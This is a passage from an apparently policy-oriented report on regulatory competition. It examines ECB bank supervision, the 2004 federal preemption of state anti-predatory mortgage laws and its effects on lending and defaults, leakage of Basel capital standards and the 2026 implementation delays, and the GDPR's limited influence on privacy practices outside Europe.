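After the ECB took over, this distance grew by about 5% more at its banks than at the others. Alves and colleagues calculated volatility once for the whole period, so the gain reflects more capital and higher profits, not steadier returns. Bad loans fell no faster on average at the ECB's banks than at the others, but they did fall faster at the ECB's banks with the most capital. In countries where supervisors had previously had wide discretion, reported bad loans rose at first, probably because the ECB made banks recognize losses they had been able to hide. The American banks also reported more bad loans under stricter examiners, so a rise in reported harm can be a sign of better supervision.

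Two earlier studies reviewed by Alves and colleagues found that credit risk fell at banks supervised by the ECB relative to smaller banks in the euro area. But if risky lending moved to smaller banks across the euro area, as it did in Germany, the comparison exaggerates the gain, because part of the difference comes from smaller banks taking on the larger banks' risks.

More distant supervisors were harder to sway. They made banks hold more capital and recognize losses sooner, and the ECB treated large and small banks' loans to the same firm more equally. But the ECB's banks became somewhat worse at judging borrowers, and risk moved to banks that it did not directly supervise. The larger banks were probably somewhat safer as a result. The evidence does not settle whether stricter supervision reduced harm across the banking system as a whole.

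Agarwal and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that local supervisors contribute their knowledge but cannot delay action indefinitely. Preset triggers would bring in the distant supervisor, particularly during downturns and at the largest banks, where local leniency is greatest.

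## When federal law overrode state limits on mortgage lending

Federal examiners rated American banks more strictly than state examiners did, but the federal government was more lenient about the terms of home loans. In 2004 a federal agency exempted national banks from state limits on risky mortgages. Less than three years later, the market for subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) began to collapse. Other lenders in the same states still had to obey the limits, so economists could compare those lenders with the national banks.

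### What the states restricted

In 1994 Congress limited the terms of mortgages with very high interest rates or fees, but it set the thresholds so high that the law covered only about 1% of subprime mortgages. North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law in 1999. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2017) reports that 20 states and the District of Columbia had laws in effect by January 2007. Eight states merely copied the federal law, according to *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010). Some did so to stop their cities from passing anything stricter.

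The stronger state laws typically limited fees and some combination of three loan features. A prepayment penalty is a fee for paying off a loan early, and it can trap borrowers in an expensive loan. A balloon payment is a large sum due at the end of a loan. Negative amortization means the monthly payments don't cover the interest, so the debt grows. Some states also required lenders to check that a borrower could repay. An earlier study by Roberto Quercia and colleagues found that refinancing loans were 20% more likely to end in foreclosure if they had prepayment penalties, and about 50% more likely if they had balloon payments.

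The laws reduced lending as well as risk. Giang Ho and Anthony Pennington-Cross compared neighboring counties across state borders and found that stricter laws led to fewer subprime applications and fewer loans. Gregory Elliehausen and colleagues also found a drop in loans in the records of eight large lenders. Di Maggio and Kermani review other research in which the laws were associated with 43% fewer prepayment penalties, 40% fewer adjustable-rate mortgages and a lower chance of default among riskier borrowers. The drop in lending hurt people who would have repaid their loans but helped those who would have lost their homes.

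### The exemption for national banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. In August 2003 it ruled that Georgia's law did not apply to National City Bank or its subprime subsidiary. In January 2004 it adopted a general rule that freed all national banks and their subsidiaries from state limits on interest rates, repayment schedules, loan size relative to home value, and other terms of credit. State law on matters such as contracts, crime and zoning still applied.

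The OCC wanted to increase home ownership, according to Di Maggio and Kermani. It still defends preemption on similar grounds. Its *Preemption Determination* (2026) argues that uniform rules let banks offer the same products in many states, which widens access to credit and lowers costs through competition. It cites a case study of Iowa, which used to make lenders pay interest on escrow accounts, where they hold borrowers' money for property taxes and insurance. Lenders had recovered most of that interest through higher fees, and the fees fell after Iowa repealed the requirement. But Iowa's rule mainly moved money between lenders and borrowers, whereas a ban on a dangerous loan term can prevent a foreclosure, which usually costs both of them money.

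National banks still faced some regulation. The 2004 rule barred them from lending based mainly on what they could recover by seizing the home, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. The OCC also issued guidelines, examined banks and could impose sanctions. Ding and colleagues describe this federal system as less stringent and more opaque than the binding state laws it displaced.

The exemption also gave lenders a reason to change supervisors. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after the rule, and national banks bought independent mortgage companies, which could then avoid state law. New Century, an independent subprime lender, warned investors that competitors owned by national banks might take some of its business. The OCC is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, so it stood to gain from making the national charter more attractive. A race to the bottom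 can therefore occur between levels of government as well as between states.

### Did the exempt banks' loans get worse?

Ding and colleagues compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, which remained under state law. Their sample of about 1.1 million loans came from mortgages that lenders made between 2002 and 2006 and sold to private investors. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, which happened with 23% of the loans.

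Defaults might have risen in states with strong laws for reasons unrelated to the exemption, such as falling house prices. The study adjusts for local prices, unemployment and borrowers' credit scores, and then uses the independent companies to capture whatever else changed:

preemption effect = change in national banks' default odds ÷ change in independent companies' default odds

Both changes are for loans in states with strong laws, relative to national banks' loans in states without them. A result of 1 means the exemption made no difference, and 1.2 means it raised the odds of default by 20%.

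The clearest result was for fixed-rate refinancing. Before the exemption, national banks' loans of this kind had 35% lower odds of default in states with strong laws than in other states. Afterward, the odds were only 14% lower. Independent companies' loans also got somewhat worse, and after accounting for that, preemption multiplied the odds of default by about 1.2. For adjustable-rate refinancing the multiplier was close to 1, and for home purchases national banks did no worse than the independents. An effect limited to refinancing is plausible because state laws generally restricted refinancing more tightly than purchases, and North Carolina's covered only refinancing.

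National banks also began to offer riskier terms. In states with strong laws, their relative odds of including a risky feature in a fixed-rate refinancing loan rose by about half, compared with less than a fifth for independent lenders.

These figures come from a 2010 draft. The published version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), still found that default risk rose more among exempt loans, but the result was most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing, where the draft had found almost no effect. The draft's estimate of 20% for fixed-rate loans is therefore best read as a rough guide. Its sample also left out loans that had already ended by December 2006, including early foreclosures.

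The comparison may understate the damage, because the independent companies changed their lending too. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2016) found that national banks made more loans with prepayment penalties after the exemption. Where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors responded by offering other risky features that state law did not restrict, such as interest-only payments. The exemption therefore weakened protection even for customers of lenders that still had to follow state law.

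### A boom before the defaults

Di Maggio and Kermani looked at whole counties instead of single loans. The exemption should have mattered only in states with laws to override, and most in the counties of those states where national banks already did much of the lending. In 2003, national banks' share of home-purchase lending ranged from 5% to 88% across counties.

The study subtracts one comparison from another. Suppose that after 2004, lending in states with strong laws grew 8 percentage points faster in counties with many national banks than in counties with few, while in states without such laws it grew 3 points slower. The estimated effect of the exemption would be 11 points. The second comparison matters because independent lenders were growing quickly everywhere for reasons unrelated to the exemption, chiefly the ease of selling loans to investors.

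In states with strong laws, annual lending rose by 11 to 15% more in the tenth of counties where national banks had the largest share than in the tenth where they had the smallest. Di Maggio and Kermani then used this extra lending to estimate how credit affected the local economy. A 10% increase in lending raised annual house price growth by 3.3 percentage points, which added up to about 10% between 2004 and 2006. It also raised employment in businesses that depend on local customers, such as shops and restaurants, by 2.2%.

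At first, fewer people fell behind on their mortgages. During the boom, the share of loans at least 90 days overdue was about 0.4 percentage points lower, against an average of 1.25%, probably because easy credit and rising house prices helped struggling borrowers keep up. But between 2008 and 2010, the share rose by about 1.5 points more in the counties with the most national banks, compared with a starting level of 4.8%, and house prices and employment also fell further there. Judged by overdue loans and jobs in 2006, the exemption would have looked like a success.

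Several checks support the results for the boom. Before 2004, lending and house prices followed similar paths in the counties being compared. In states without strong laws, counties with many national banks showed no significant change after the exemption. The effect was only slightly smaller when Di Maggio and Kermani compared neighborhoods within 10 or 15 miles of a border between a state with a strong law and a state without one. They acknowledge that the evidence for the bust is weaker, because much else happened between the 2004 rule change and 2008.

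### How much of the crisis did preemption cause?

Preemption was one of several causes of the mortgage crisis, and probably not the largest. Lenders that remained under state law made many of the worst loans. According to the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group that opposed preemption, national banks' share of subprime lending in the stricter states rose from 9% in 2004 to 20% in 2007, so other lenders still made about 80% of those loans in 2007. Some of those lenders were federally chartered savings institutions, which a different agency had exempted from state law in 1996. Ding and colleagues also found that independent companies' loans defaulted more often than national banks' loans in every category, before and after the national banks' exemption.

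Other researchers emphasize lax screening of loans that lenders planned to sell, fraud in applications, and flawed credit ratings. Manuel Adelino and colleagues argue that middle-class borrowers with good credit also played a significant part. State laws against predatory lending did little to restrict loans to these borrowers.

Di Maggio and Kermani estimate that more credit for riskier borrowers explains 17 to 30% of the boom and bust in house prices. In their introduction, they attribute 20 to 30% of the rise in prices to preemption itself. But the underlying calculation counts the entire national increase in subprime lending, including in states that had no strong law to override, so preemption's own share must be smaller. The same calculation attributes 15% of the rise in overdue loans during the bust to this increase in lending, which is also too high an estimate for preemption alone.

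The two main studies measure what happened when a federal ceiling replaced strict state limits with weak federal ones, so they are not evidence that federal rules are worse in general. A national law as strict as North Carolina's would have kept the limits on national banks and extended them to the roughly 30 states without a strong law. It would also have removed the advantage of switching charters. Ding and colleagues recommended a federal floor. If a federal law preempts state laws, on AI or any other subject, its strictness matters more than the fact that it is federal.

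### Congress narrows preemption

Congress adopted much of that approach in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act required mortgage lenders in every state to check that borrowers could repay, and generally allowed states to go further. It also made preemption harder. Federal law now overrides a state consumer finance law for national banks only if the state law discriminates against them, "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers, or is preempted by some other federal law. The OCC must judge state laws case by case and support its conclusions with substantial evidence. The act also ended the exemption for the banks' subsidiaries.

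Courts still disagree about what counts as significant interference. New York requires lenders to pay at least 2% interest on escrow accounts, and Bank of America refused to pay it. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the bank because the state law would exert control over a federal banking power. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out that decision. It told lower courts to compare a disputed state law with the laws in its earlier preemption cases, but it did not decide whether federal law overrides New York's.

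The lower courts then split. In 2025, two other appeals courts upheld similar laws in Rhode Island and California, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The Supreme Court declined to review the Rhode Island case in April 2026. Two weeks later, the Second Circuit again ruled for Bank of America, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second Circuit reaffirms preemption of New York's mortgage escrow interest law* (2026).

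In May 2026 the OCC declared that federal law overrides New York's requirement and those of 13 other states and territories. Opponents objected that the agency had too little evidence. The OCC replied that preemption is fundamentally a question of law, and that it had not relied on technical studies or data and did not need to. On that view, the agency can override a state protection without measuring what the protection achieves.

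Ten states sued in August to block the new rules (Finkelstein, 2026, *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption*). In October the Supreme Court asked for the Trump administration's views on whether to hear a set of escrow cases (Law360, *Justices Seek Trump Admin's Views In Escrow-Interest Fight*). Much less is at stake for each borrower than in 2004, because the dispute is over a few dollars of interest and federal law still requires lenders to check that borrowers can repay. But the OCC is again replacing a state requirement with the bank's discretion, and a Supreme Court ruling in its favor could make it easier to override more important state protections.

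## International capital standards for banks

The OCC could exempt national banks from state mortgage laws because federal law outranks state law. No international body has that kind of power over bank capital. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, writes the international standards, but under its charter its decisions have no legal force. A Basel standard binds a bank only after a national government or regulator, or the EU for its members, enacts it.

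### Why governments wanted a common minimum

Suppose a bank's loans amount to €50 billion in risk-weighted assets. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, it needs €4 billion in capital. A foreign competitor with a minimum of 4% could make the same loans with €2 billion. The competitor could probably lend more cheaply, because shareholders usually expect higher returns than depositors and bondholders do. But a loss of €3 billion would make it insolvent, while the first bank would still have €1 billion in capital.

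Economists disagree about how large this cost advantage is. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) reviews a large body of evidence that equity is the most expensive way for a bank to fund itself, but notes that Anat Admati and colleagues doubt the difference is large. If Admati and her colleagues are right, a country with strict capital rules loses little business, and governments worry too much about foreign competition.

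In the 1980s, after Latin American governments stopped repaying American banks, Congress wanted the banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that Japanese competitors, which held much less, would undercut them. American and British regulators agreed on joint rules in 1987, and the Basel Committee adopted its first accord, Basel I, in 1988. It set a minimum capital ratio of 8%, with at least half of the capital in "tier 1", which is mostly shareholders' equity. Governments also had to consider that a failing bank can leave creditors in other countries unpaid. Central banks had created the Committee because the collapse of the German bank Herstatt did this in 1974.

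According to Aiyar and colleagues, the Committee set the ratios in the first standard close to what banks already had and defined capital so that banks could comply without raising much more. Patricia Jackson and colleagues reported in 1999 that the average ratio at large banks in the main industrial countries still rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Investors and national regulators were also pressing banks to hold more capital, so the accord accounts for only part of the increase.

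Basel II (2004) let banks estimate risk with their own models. Basel III, the response to the 2008 financial crisis, required more common equity, the kind of capital that absorbs losses most reliably. Its final part, which the Committee agreed in 2017, includes an "output floor" that prevents a bank's models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives.

### Grades without penalties

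The Committee cannot fine a country that ignores its standards, but since 2012 it has published grades of its members' rules. Reviewers from other member countries compare a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text, section by section, and estimate how much each difference changes the capital ratios of internationally active banks. They then grade the rules as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

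Some countries respond to this pressure. China, Brazil and Switzerland all corrected some of their rules before their reviews ended. The EU was less responsive. In 2014 it received the second-worst grade, partly because it exempted banks' derivatives with most non-financial companies from one of the capital charges, and it still does. The United States was graded largely compliant in the same year.

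The grades also cover only the text of the rules, so they would not reflect the difference between supervision by the ECB and by the German authorities. Banks under the two supervisors reported different risk weights for the same borrowers under the same law.

### Where the money goes

If strict rules are costly, banks should move business to countries with lighter ones. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) tested this in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, using data on lending from 26 countries to 120 others. That lending had grown from $1.3 trillion in 1990 to almost $34 trillion in 2007. They found strong evidence that banks transferred funds to markets with fewer regulations, and warned of a possible "race to the bottom."

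The pattern was much stronger when the receiving country was a developed one with strong property and creditor rights. Banks apparently want light regulation only where courts will help them get their money back. That limits the number of attractive destinations, and most of them belong to the Basel Committee, so a standard that its members actually adopted could prevent much of the displacement. The study measured where money went, not whether it was lost, and a loan to a sound company in a lightly regulated country may do no harm.

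Steven Ongena, Alexander Popov and Gregory Udell came closer to measuring risk in a 2013 study of 155 banks that lent to 9,613 firms in 16 countries, mostly in eastern Europe. Banks that faced higher capital requirements and tighter limits on their activities at home had lower lending standards abroad. The effect was stronger where the home supervisor was less effective. This is a correlation, and countries with strict rules may differ in other ways. But it suggests that strict rules with weak supervision can lead a bank to take risks in places its supervisor rarely checks.

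### How much of a British rule leaked

Britain offers a more precise estimate because its regulator, then the Financial Services Authority, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23%. The regulator based these minimums mainly on a bank's organization, systems and reporting, not on its recent lending, so when a bank's requirement rose and its lending fell, the requirement was probably the cause.

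Britain's capital requirements did not apply to every bank in the country. A foreign bank can operate in Britain through a subsidiary, which is a separate British company, or through a branch, which is legally part of the foreign bank. Subsidiaries had to meet the British requirement, while branches followed their home country's rules, which usually required a flat 8%. Of the 277 banks that Aiyar and colleagues studied, 173 were foreign branches.

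When the regulator raised requirements, the banks it covered cut their lending. To see whether branches filled the gap, Aiyar and colleagues matched each branch with a reference group of regulated banks and looked at what the branch did when that group's requirements rose. Branches lent more. The offset is:

offset = extra lending by branches ÷ lending cut by regulated banks

The offset has to be calculated from amounts of money rather than percentages, because the two groups differ in size. Suppose regulated banks with £300 billion in loans cut their lending by 6%, or £18 billion, and branches with £60 billion in loans increase theirs by 10%, or £6 billion. The offset is then one-third, and total lending falls by £12 billion instead of £18 billion. The study also found an offset of roughly one-third.

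The leak did not defeat the rule if the regulator wanted sturdier banks, because the banks it supervised still had higher capital requirements. If the aim was to restrain a credit boom, the rule lost a third of its effect, and some lending moved to banks with less capital. Those banks can still harm people in the host country. When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki failed in 2008, British authorities had to repay the savers at its UK branch.

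Some of the leakage came from foreign groups that moved loans from their British subsidiary to their British branch. A companion paper by Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) in *Economic Policy* found that branches also won business from unrelated banks. Allowing each group only a subsidiary or a branch would therefore not stop all of the leakage. The paper concluded that only international cooperation would prevent the arbitrage.

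### A kinder reading of arbitrage

Takeovers look less harmful. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, Karolyi and Taboada (2015) examined 916 cross-border deals between 1995 and 2012. Buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than their targets, which is consistent with trying to escape regulation. But the target's share price and the two banks' combined value rose more when the buyer came from a stricter country. Karolyi and Taboada interpret this as a sign that the arbitrage is mostly benign and the deals create value.

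But share prices are a weak test of safety, because shareholders also gain when a bank takes risks that taxpayers will pay for. According to a footnote in the article, buyers might be getting this kind of subsidy from their home country's safety net. A better reason for optimism is that Basel standards apply to a banking group as a whole, so a takeover brings the acquired bank's loans under the buyer's home requirements. By contrast, a British borrower who switches from a British bank to a foreign branch moves the loan outside British requirements.

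Even identical capital rules might not stop a race to the bottom. In a 2003 model by Viral Acharya, which Karolyi and Taboada describe, countries share a capital standard but differ in how readily they let failing banks stay open. Banks in the more forgiving countries take more risk, which cuts into the profits of banks elsewhere and drives some out of the market. Boyer and Kempf (2016), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Efficiency of Banking Regulation*, argue that when banks can invest anywhere, regulators mainly lose the ability to regulate risk efficiently, rather than weakening their standards.

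### Making the rule follow the loan

The Montreal Protocol dealt with displacement by restricting trade with non-members. Banking has a gentler remedy called reciprocity, in which one country's supervisor applies another country's requirement to its own banks. Basel III uses it for the countercyclical buffer, an extra layer of capital that a country can require during a credit boom and release in a downturn. Each country sets a rate for loans to its own residents, and a bank's total buffer is the average of those rates, weighted by where it lends:

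buffer = sum of (share of lending in each country × that country's rate)

Suppose Britain sets a countercyclical capital buffer rate of 2% while every other country's rate is zero. A French bank with a quarter of its lending in Britain must then hold extra capital equal to 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, and its French supervisor enforces this. The bank faces the same buffer rate on a British loan as its British competitors do, whether it lends through a branch, through a subsidiary or directly from Paris. Britain's rule therefore applies to foreign banks' British lending without the British authorities having to supervise those banks.

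The Basel standard makes reciprocity compulsory only for buffer rates up to 2.5%. The home country can decline to match higher rates and most other national measures, so the bank-by-bank requirements in the British study would still leak today. Reciprocity also doesn't cover investment funds and other lenders that are not banks. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2012), in *Does macro-pru leak?*, presented their results as evidence for the debate over this buffer, but their data end in 2007, before it existed. The results therefore show the size of the leakage but not how well reciprocity reduces it.

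### The final rules at the end of 2026

Governments planned to apply the last part of Basel III from January 2022, then postponed it to January 2023 because of the pandemic. Almost four years after that second date, the three largest Western jurisdictions are still at different stages. The most contested part is the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), which sets how much capital banks must hold against losses on the shares, bonds and derivatives they trade.

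| Jurisdiction | Other final Basel III rules | Trading rules (FRTB) |
|---|---|---|
| EU | In force since January 2025 | Due in January 2027, with relief until the end of 2029 |
| UK | Due in January 2027 | Standard formula due in January 2027, banks' own models in 2028 |
| US | Not final | Not final |

In 2023, American regulators proposed rules that went well beyond the Basel text and would have raised capital requirements by 16% at the affected bank holding companies. The proposal failed because Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors opposed it, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). A 2024 revision cut the increase to 9% for the very largest banks. In March 2026 the regulators started again with proposals that they expected to "modestly decrease" total capital in the banking system (Federal Reserve,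 *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*, 2026). On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that final rules would come shortly but gave no date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

The new American proposals are weaker in some ways and stricter in others. They drop the output floor, but they also stop the largest banks from using their own models for credit risk, where the floor would have mattered most. According to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), banks with roughly $100 billion to $700 billion in assets would also have to count most unrealized losses on certain securities against their capital, which Silicon Valley Bank did not have to do before it failed in 2023.

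Britain published its final rules in January 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026). The EU is keeping its January 2027 date for the trading rules, but it is granting so much relief that Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) called the plan a delay. Any bank whose requirement would go up can apply a multiplier to cancel the increase. If the new rules raised a bank's requirement from €1 billion to €1.25 billion, a multiplier of 0.8 would bring it back to €1 billion. Banks whose requirement falls keep the reduction. If every eligible bank uses the option, total capital for trading risks can fall but not rise. The European Parliament and national governments had up to six months from June 2026 to veto the plan.

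### Who was following whom?

The European and British authorities openly cited other countries. When the Bank of England announced a one-year delay to January 2027, it said it wanted "greater clarity" about American plans and had also considered competitiveness and growth. Earlier that month, Sam Woods, a deputy governor, had said Britain should stay out of a "race to the bottom," according to Zawya's *BoE delays Basel bank capital rules by one year*. A previous six-month delay was also based partly on what other jurisdictions were doing. But the British government was also pressing regulators to promote growth, and might have wanted a delay whatever the Americans did.

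The EU's main capital regulation lets the European Commission postpone the trading rules by up to two years, and soften them for up to three, if other countries deviate significantly from the Basel standard. The Commission has now used both powers in full. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) gives American and British delays and departures from the standard as the reason, and copies some of those departures. For example, the Basel text requires banks to test whether a trading desk's risk model matches the desk's actual profits and losses, and a desk that fails must use the standard formula. Other jurisdictions made the test a monitoring exercise, at least temporarily, and the EU will now do the same. The Commission also made this change because some desks had failed the test even though their models were not necessarily faulty.

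American regulators mostly had domestic reasons for easing capital requirements. They wanted to boost lending, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026), and their March announcement named no other country. The House Financial Services Committee's *Committee Republicans Call for Balanced Approach to Basel III Endgame Capital Rules* (2025) summarizes an earlier letter in which House Republicans urged them not to restrict credit or harm growth. Andy Barr, who chaired the House subcommittee on financial institutions, did complain that American banks had to hold more capital than standards in other countries required, as the ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. But the 2023 proposal had failed because it was unpopular at home. The EU also had its stricter credit rules in force by January 2025, which should have made the United States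 less worried about being undercut.

This race to the bottom was one-sided. The United States acted largely for domestic reasons, and the EU and Britain then held back so that their banks would not be at a disadvantage. Officials can use foreign competition as an excuse for what their own banks want, so their stated reasons are not proof. The EU's behavior is better evidence that competition mattered, because it applied the rules on ordinary lending without waiting for the United States and held back only on trading, where the Commission says banks can easily compete across borders. Britain fits this explanation less well because it delayed the whole package.

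The rules are also still far from the weakest they could be. Britain kept its original date of January 2030 for full implementation, and American regulators expect capital to stay well above its level before the 2008 crisis. So far, the public has mainly lost the extra capital that banks would have held against trading losses. No one can yet say how much harm that capital would have prevented, because no crisis has tested banks without it.

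The temporary relief may also become permanent. The Commission planned lasting changes to the trading rules so that EU banks could compete on equal terms with American ones (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). By December it was likely to drop a rebate on the standard formula from those final reforms (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*). Britain was still reviewing American and European proposals before settling its own rules on internal models (Devasabai, 2026, *BoE’s Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*).

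The Basel standards have no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's trade limits. A country that delays a Basel standard may even win business from members that adopt it, and the EU is responding by relaxing its own rules. The EU and Britain could instead refuse branch licenses to banks from countries that fall short of the standards, but today that would shut out the largest American banks.

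## EU data protection law inside and outside Europe

Unlike the Basel standards, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies directly to many companies outside the EU. It took effect on May 25, 2018, and is the best-known example of the Brussels effect. There is strong evidence that other governments copied EU data protection law. The evidence is mixed on whether companies changed their conduct where the law doesn't apply, and there is little evidence that people outside Europe gained much privacy.

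The GDPR requires a company to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using anyone's personal data, and to collect no more than it needs. People can ask to see, correct or delete what a company holds about them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Before 2018, the maximum fine ranged from €12,000 to €600,000 depending on the member state, according to *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022).

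### Which companies the law reaches

A company based in the EU must follow the GDPR for all its users, wherever they live. A company based elsewhere must follow it for people in the EU if it offers them goods or services or monitors their behavior. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that this second rule depends on where people are, not their nationality. It covers an American company that puts tracking cookies on computers in the EU, even if some of those computers belong to American tourists.

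The GDPR requires a Californian company to protect its German users' data. The de facto Brussels effect occurs only when a company outside the EU gives the same protection to users outside the EU, the only combination of company and user location that the GDPR does not cover.

### Rewards for similar laws

The GDPR also restricts sending personal data out of the EU. If the European Commission decides that another country's protection is "adequate," companies can send data there without extra safeguards. Otherwise, they usually need special contracts and must check whether the foreign country's laws would undermine those contracts. A government that wants its companies to process European data therefore has a reason to pass a similar law.

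The EU lets personal data flow to another country without extra safeguards only if the European Commission finds that the country protects it adequately. Schwartz (2019) found that this requirement gave the EU significant leverage, but that the EU negotiated with each country and applied the test flexibly. For example, the Commission approved Japan in 2019 after Japan agreed to supplementary rules for data that arrives from the EU, so some of the extra protection covers Europeans' data in Japan but not Japanese people's data. The United States has never passed a general privacy law, but the Commission has approved three successive arrangements for American companies. The EU's highest court struck down the first two, in 2015 and 2020.

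Countries also had reasons other than trade to adopt laws like the GDPR. CEPA, a think tank that maps these laws, says many countries did so partly because they share Europe's concerns and partly to keep data flowing. Albania's parliament, for instance, passed a law in December 2024 that explicitly follows the GDPR. Siegmann and Anderljung likewise conclude that other countries copied EU data protection law mostly because they found it an attractive blueprint, and that this copying began before the GDPR.

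By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws*. An average of 5.4 countries a year have adopted one since 2020, compared with 3.3 a year over the whole period since Sweden passed the first national law in 1973. But the total includes the EU's own members and many laws older than the GDPR, so it doesn't show how many countries copied the GDPR. It also depends on what qualifies as a privacy law. *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, by Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, reports that the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted only 144 countries in January 2025.

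Neither count measures whether these laws are enforced. Brazil modeled its law closely on the GDPR, but its regulator has mostly punished data breaches rather than tracking without consent (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026, *Global Web, Local Privacy?*). Singapore and South Africa have had privacy laws for more than a decade but have done little to enforce users' consent choices. South Korean law requires consent before tracking, yet 76% of popular Korean websites connected to at least one tracker and fewer than 2% showed a cookie banner. Even so, the average Korean site connected to about as few trackers as the average Spanish one, so missing banners don't always mean heavy tracking.

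### Fewer trackers, mainly in Europe

When someone opens a news site, the page usually also contacts other companies' servers, for example to load advertisements or count visitors. Each of these companies can learn something about the visitor. Peukert and colleagues counted such contacts on 110,706 websites every two weeks or so from May 2017 to November 2018. The average site contacted about 16 outside domains. For each group of websites, their model was, in outline:

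log of domains contacted = website's usual level + trend before the GDPR + trend after it + jump when it took effect

The jump shows how far the number fell right away, apart from any longer trend:

| Website based in | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | All outside domains | Domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
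| Elsewhere | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is the best evidence for a de facto Brussels effect in privacy, but the effect was small and didn't last. A 2.2% drop means that sites in that group contacted, on average, about one fewer domain for every three sites. By November 2018, these websites contacted far more outside domains than they had just before the GDPR. Their cookie use had returned to its earlier level by October, while websites covered by the law kept theirs lower.

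The GDPR could have influenced every group of websites that Peukert and colleagues studied, so they relied on timing to identify its effect. They checked whether the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke two months before the law took effect, could explain the drop. Contacts with Facebook's servers fell in most groups after the scandal, but they fell much more when the GDPR took effect.

The reason for the drop outside Europe is less clear. Bradford's theory concerns companies that sell in Europe, but many of the websites in the last row had no European audience. Some owners may have feared the law covered them anyway, because regulators had not yet explained how they would decide whether a foreign website targeted Europeans. If so, the effect would fade as owners realized it didn't, which fits the data.

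The GDPR also had a side effect on competition. Fewer companies collected data, but websites cut their contacts with smaller technology firms more than with Google, the largest collector. Google's market share rose by about 0.3 percentage points from just under 30%.

In a newer study, Yu and colleagues found a much larger difference between Europe and elsewhere. They visited the same popular websites from servers in ten countries, without clicking on any cookie banners. Among the 420 sites that loaded from every location, the average site connected to 4.8 trackers when visited from Germany or Spain and 9.7 when visited from the other eight countries. California had the highest figure, 11.7. Because the websites were the same, differences between European and American companies cannot explain the gap.

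Cookie banners spread further than protection against tracking did. About 310 of the 420 sites showed a banner in Germany, and 119 showed one in all ten countries. But a site with a banner may still track visitors before they agree. Yu and colleagues see a moderate Brussels effect in the banners, but conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield" that protects people in Europe.

Protection from tracking may depend more on enforcement than on the wording of the law. Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa also require consent for tracking, but websites tracked visitors there more heavily than in Germany or Spain. The study covers only ten countries, too few to prove this, and their advertising markets differ in other ways. It also counts connections rather than what companies later did with the data, and the harm from an extra connection may vary greatly.

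### What American companies promised

*Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter 2022) tracked what 693 websites promised users in their privacy policies for almost two years from November 2017. The sample included 357 American and other non-EU sites. If treating Europeans and Americans differently were too expensive, the policies shown to Americans should have changed as much as those shown to Europeans.

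Half of the privacy policies shown to Americans gained at least 10% new text between April and July 2018, compared with only 6% over three months the previous winter. But 37% gained no new text, and only 18% changed as much as Google's and Facebook's, which were more than three-quarters new. Among European websites, 44% changed that much. The average policy shown to Americans grew by 17%, and by only 19% among companies that also served Europeans, compared with 60% for European websites.

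Some companies treated European and American users differently in their privacy policies. Three days before the GDPR took effect, Amazon changed the policies on its European sites but not the one on its American site. WhatsApp published a new policy in Germany but kept its American policy from 2016 until at least January 2020. Pinterest showed everyone the same document but offered the rights to see, correct and delete data only to European users.

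Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) seem to contradict this in *Filling the Void*. They found that 75% of the companies in their sample used the same privacy policy for their American and European websites, and that this fits the theory that separate standards are costly to maintain. The samples differ, but both findings can be true, because a company can give everyone the same document and still reserve the most valuable rights for Europeans, as Pinterest does. Frankenreiter found this to be common, and concluded that only a small minority of American services extended GDPR-style protection worldwide.

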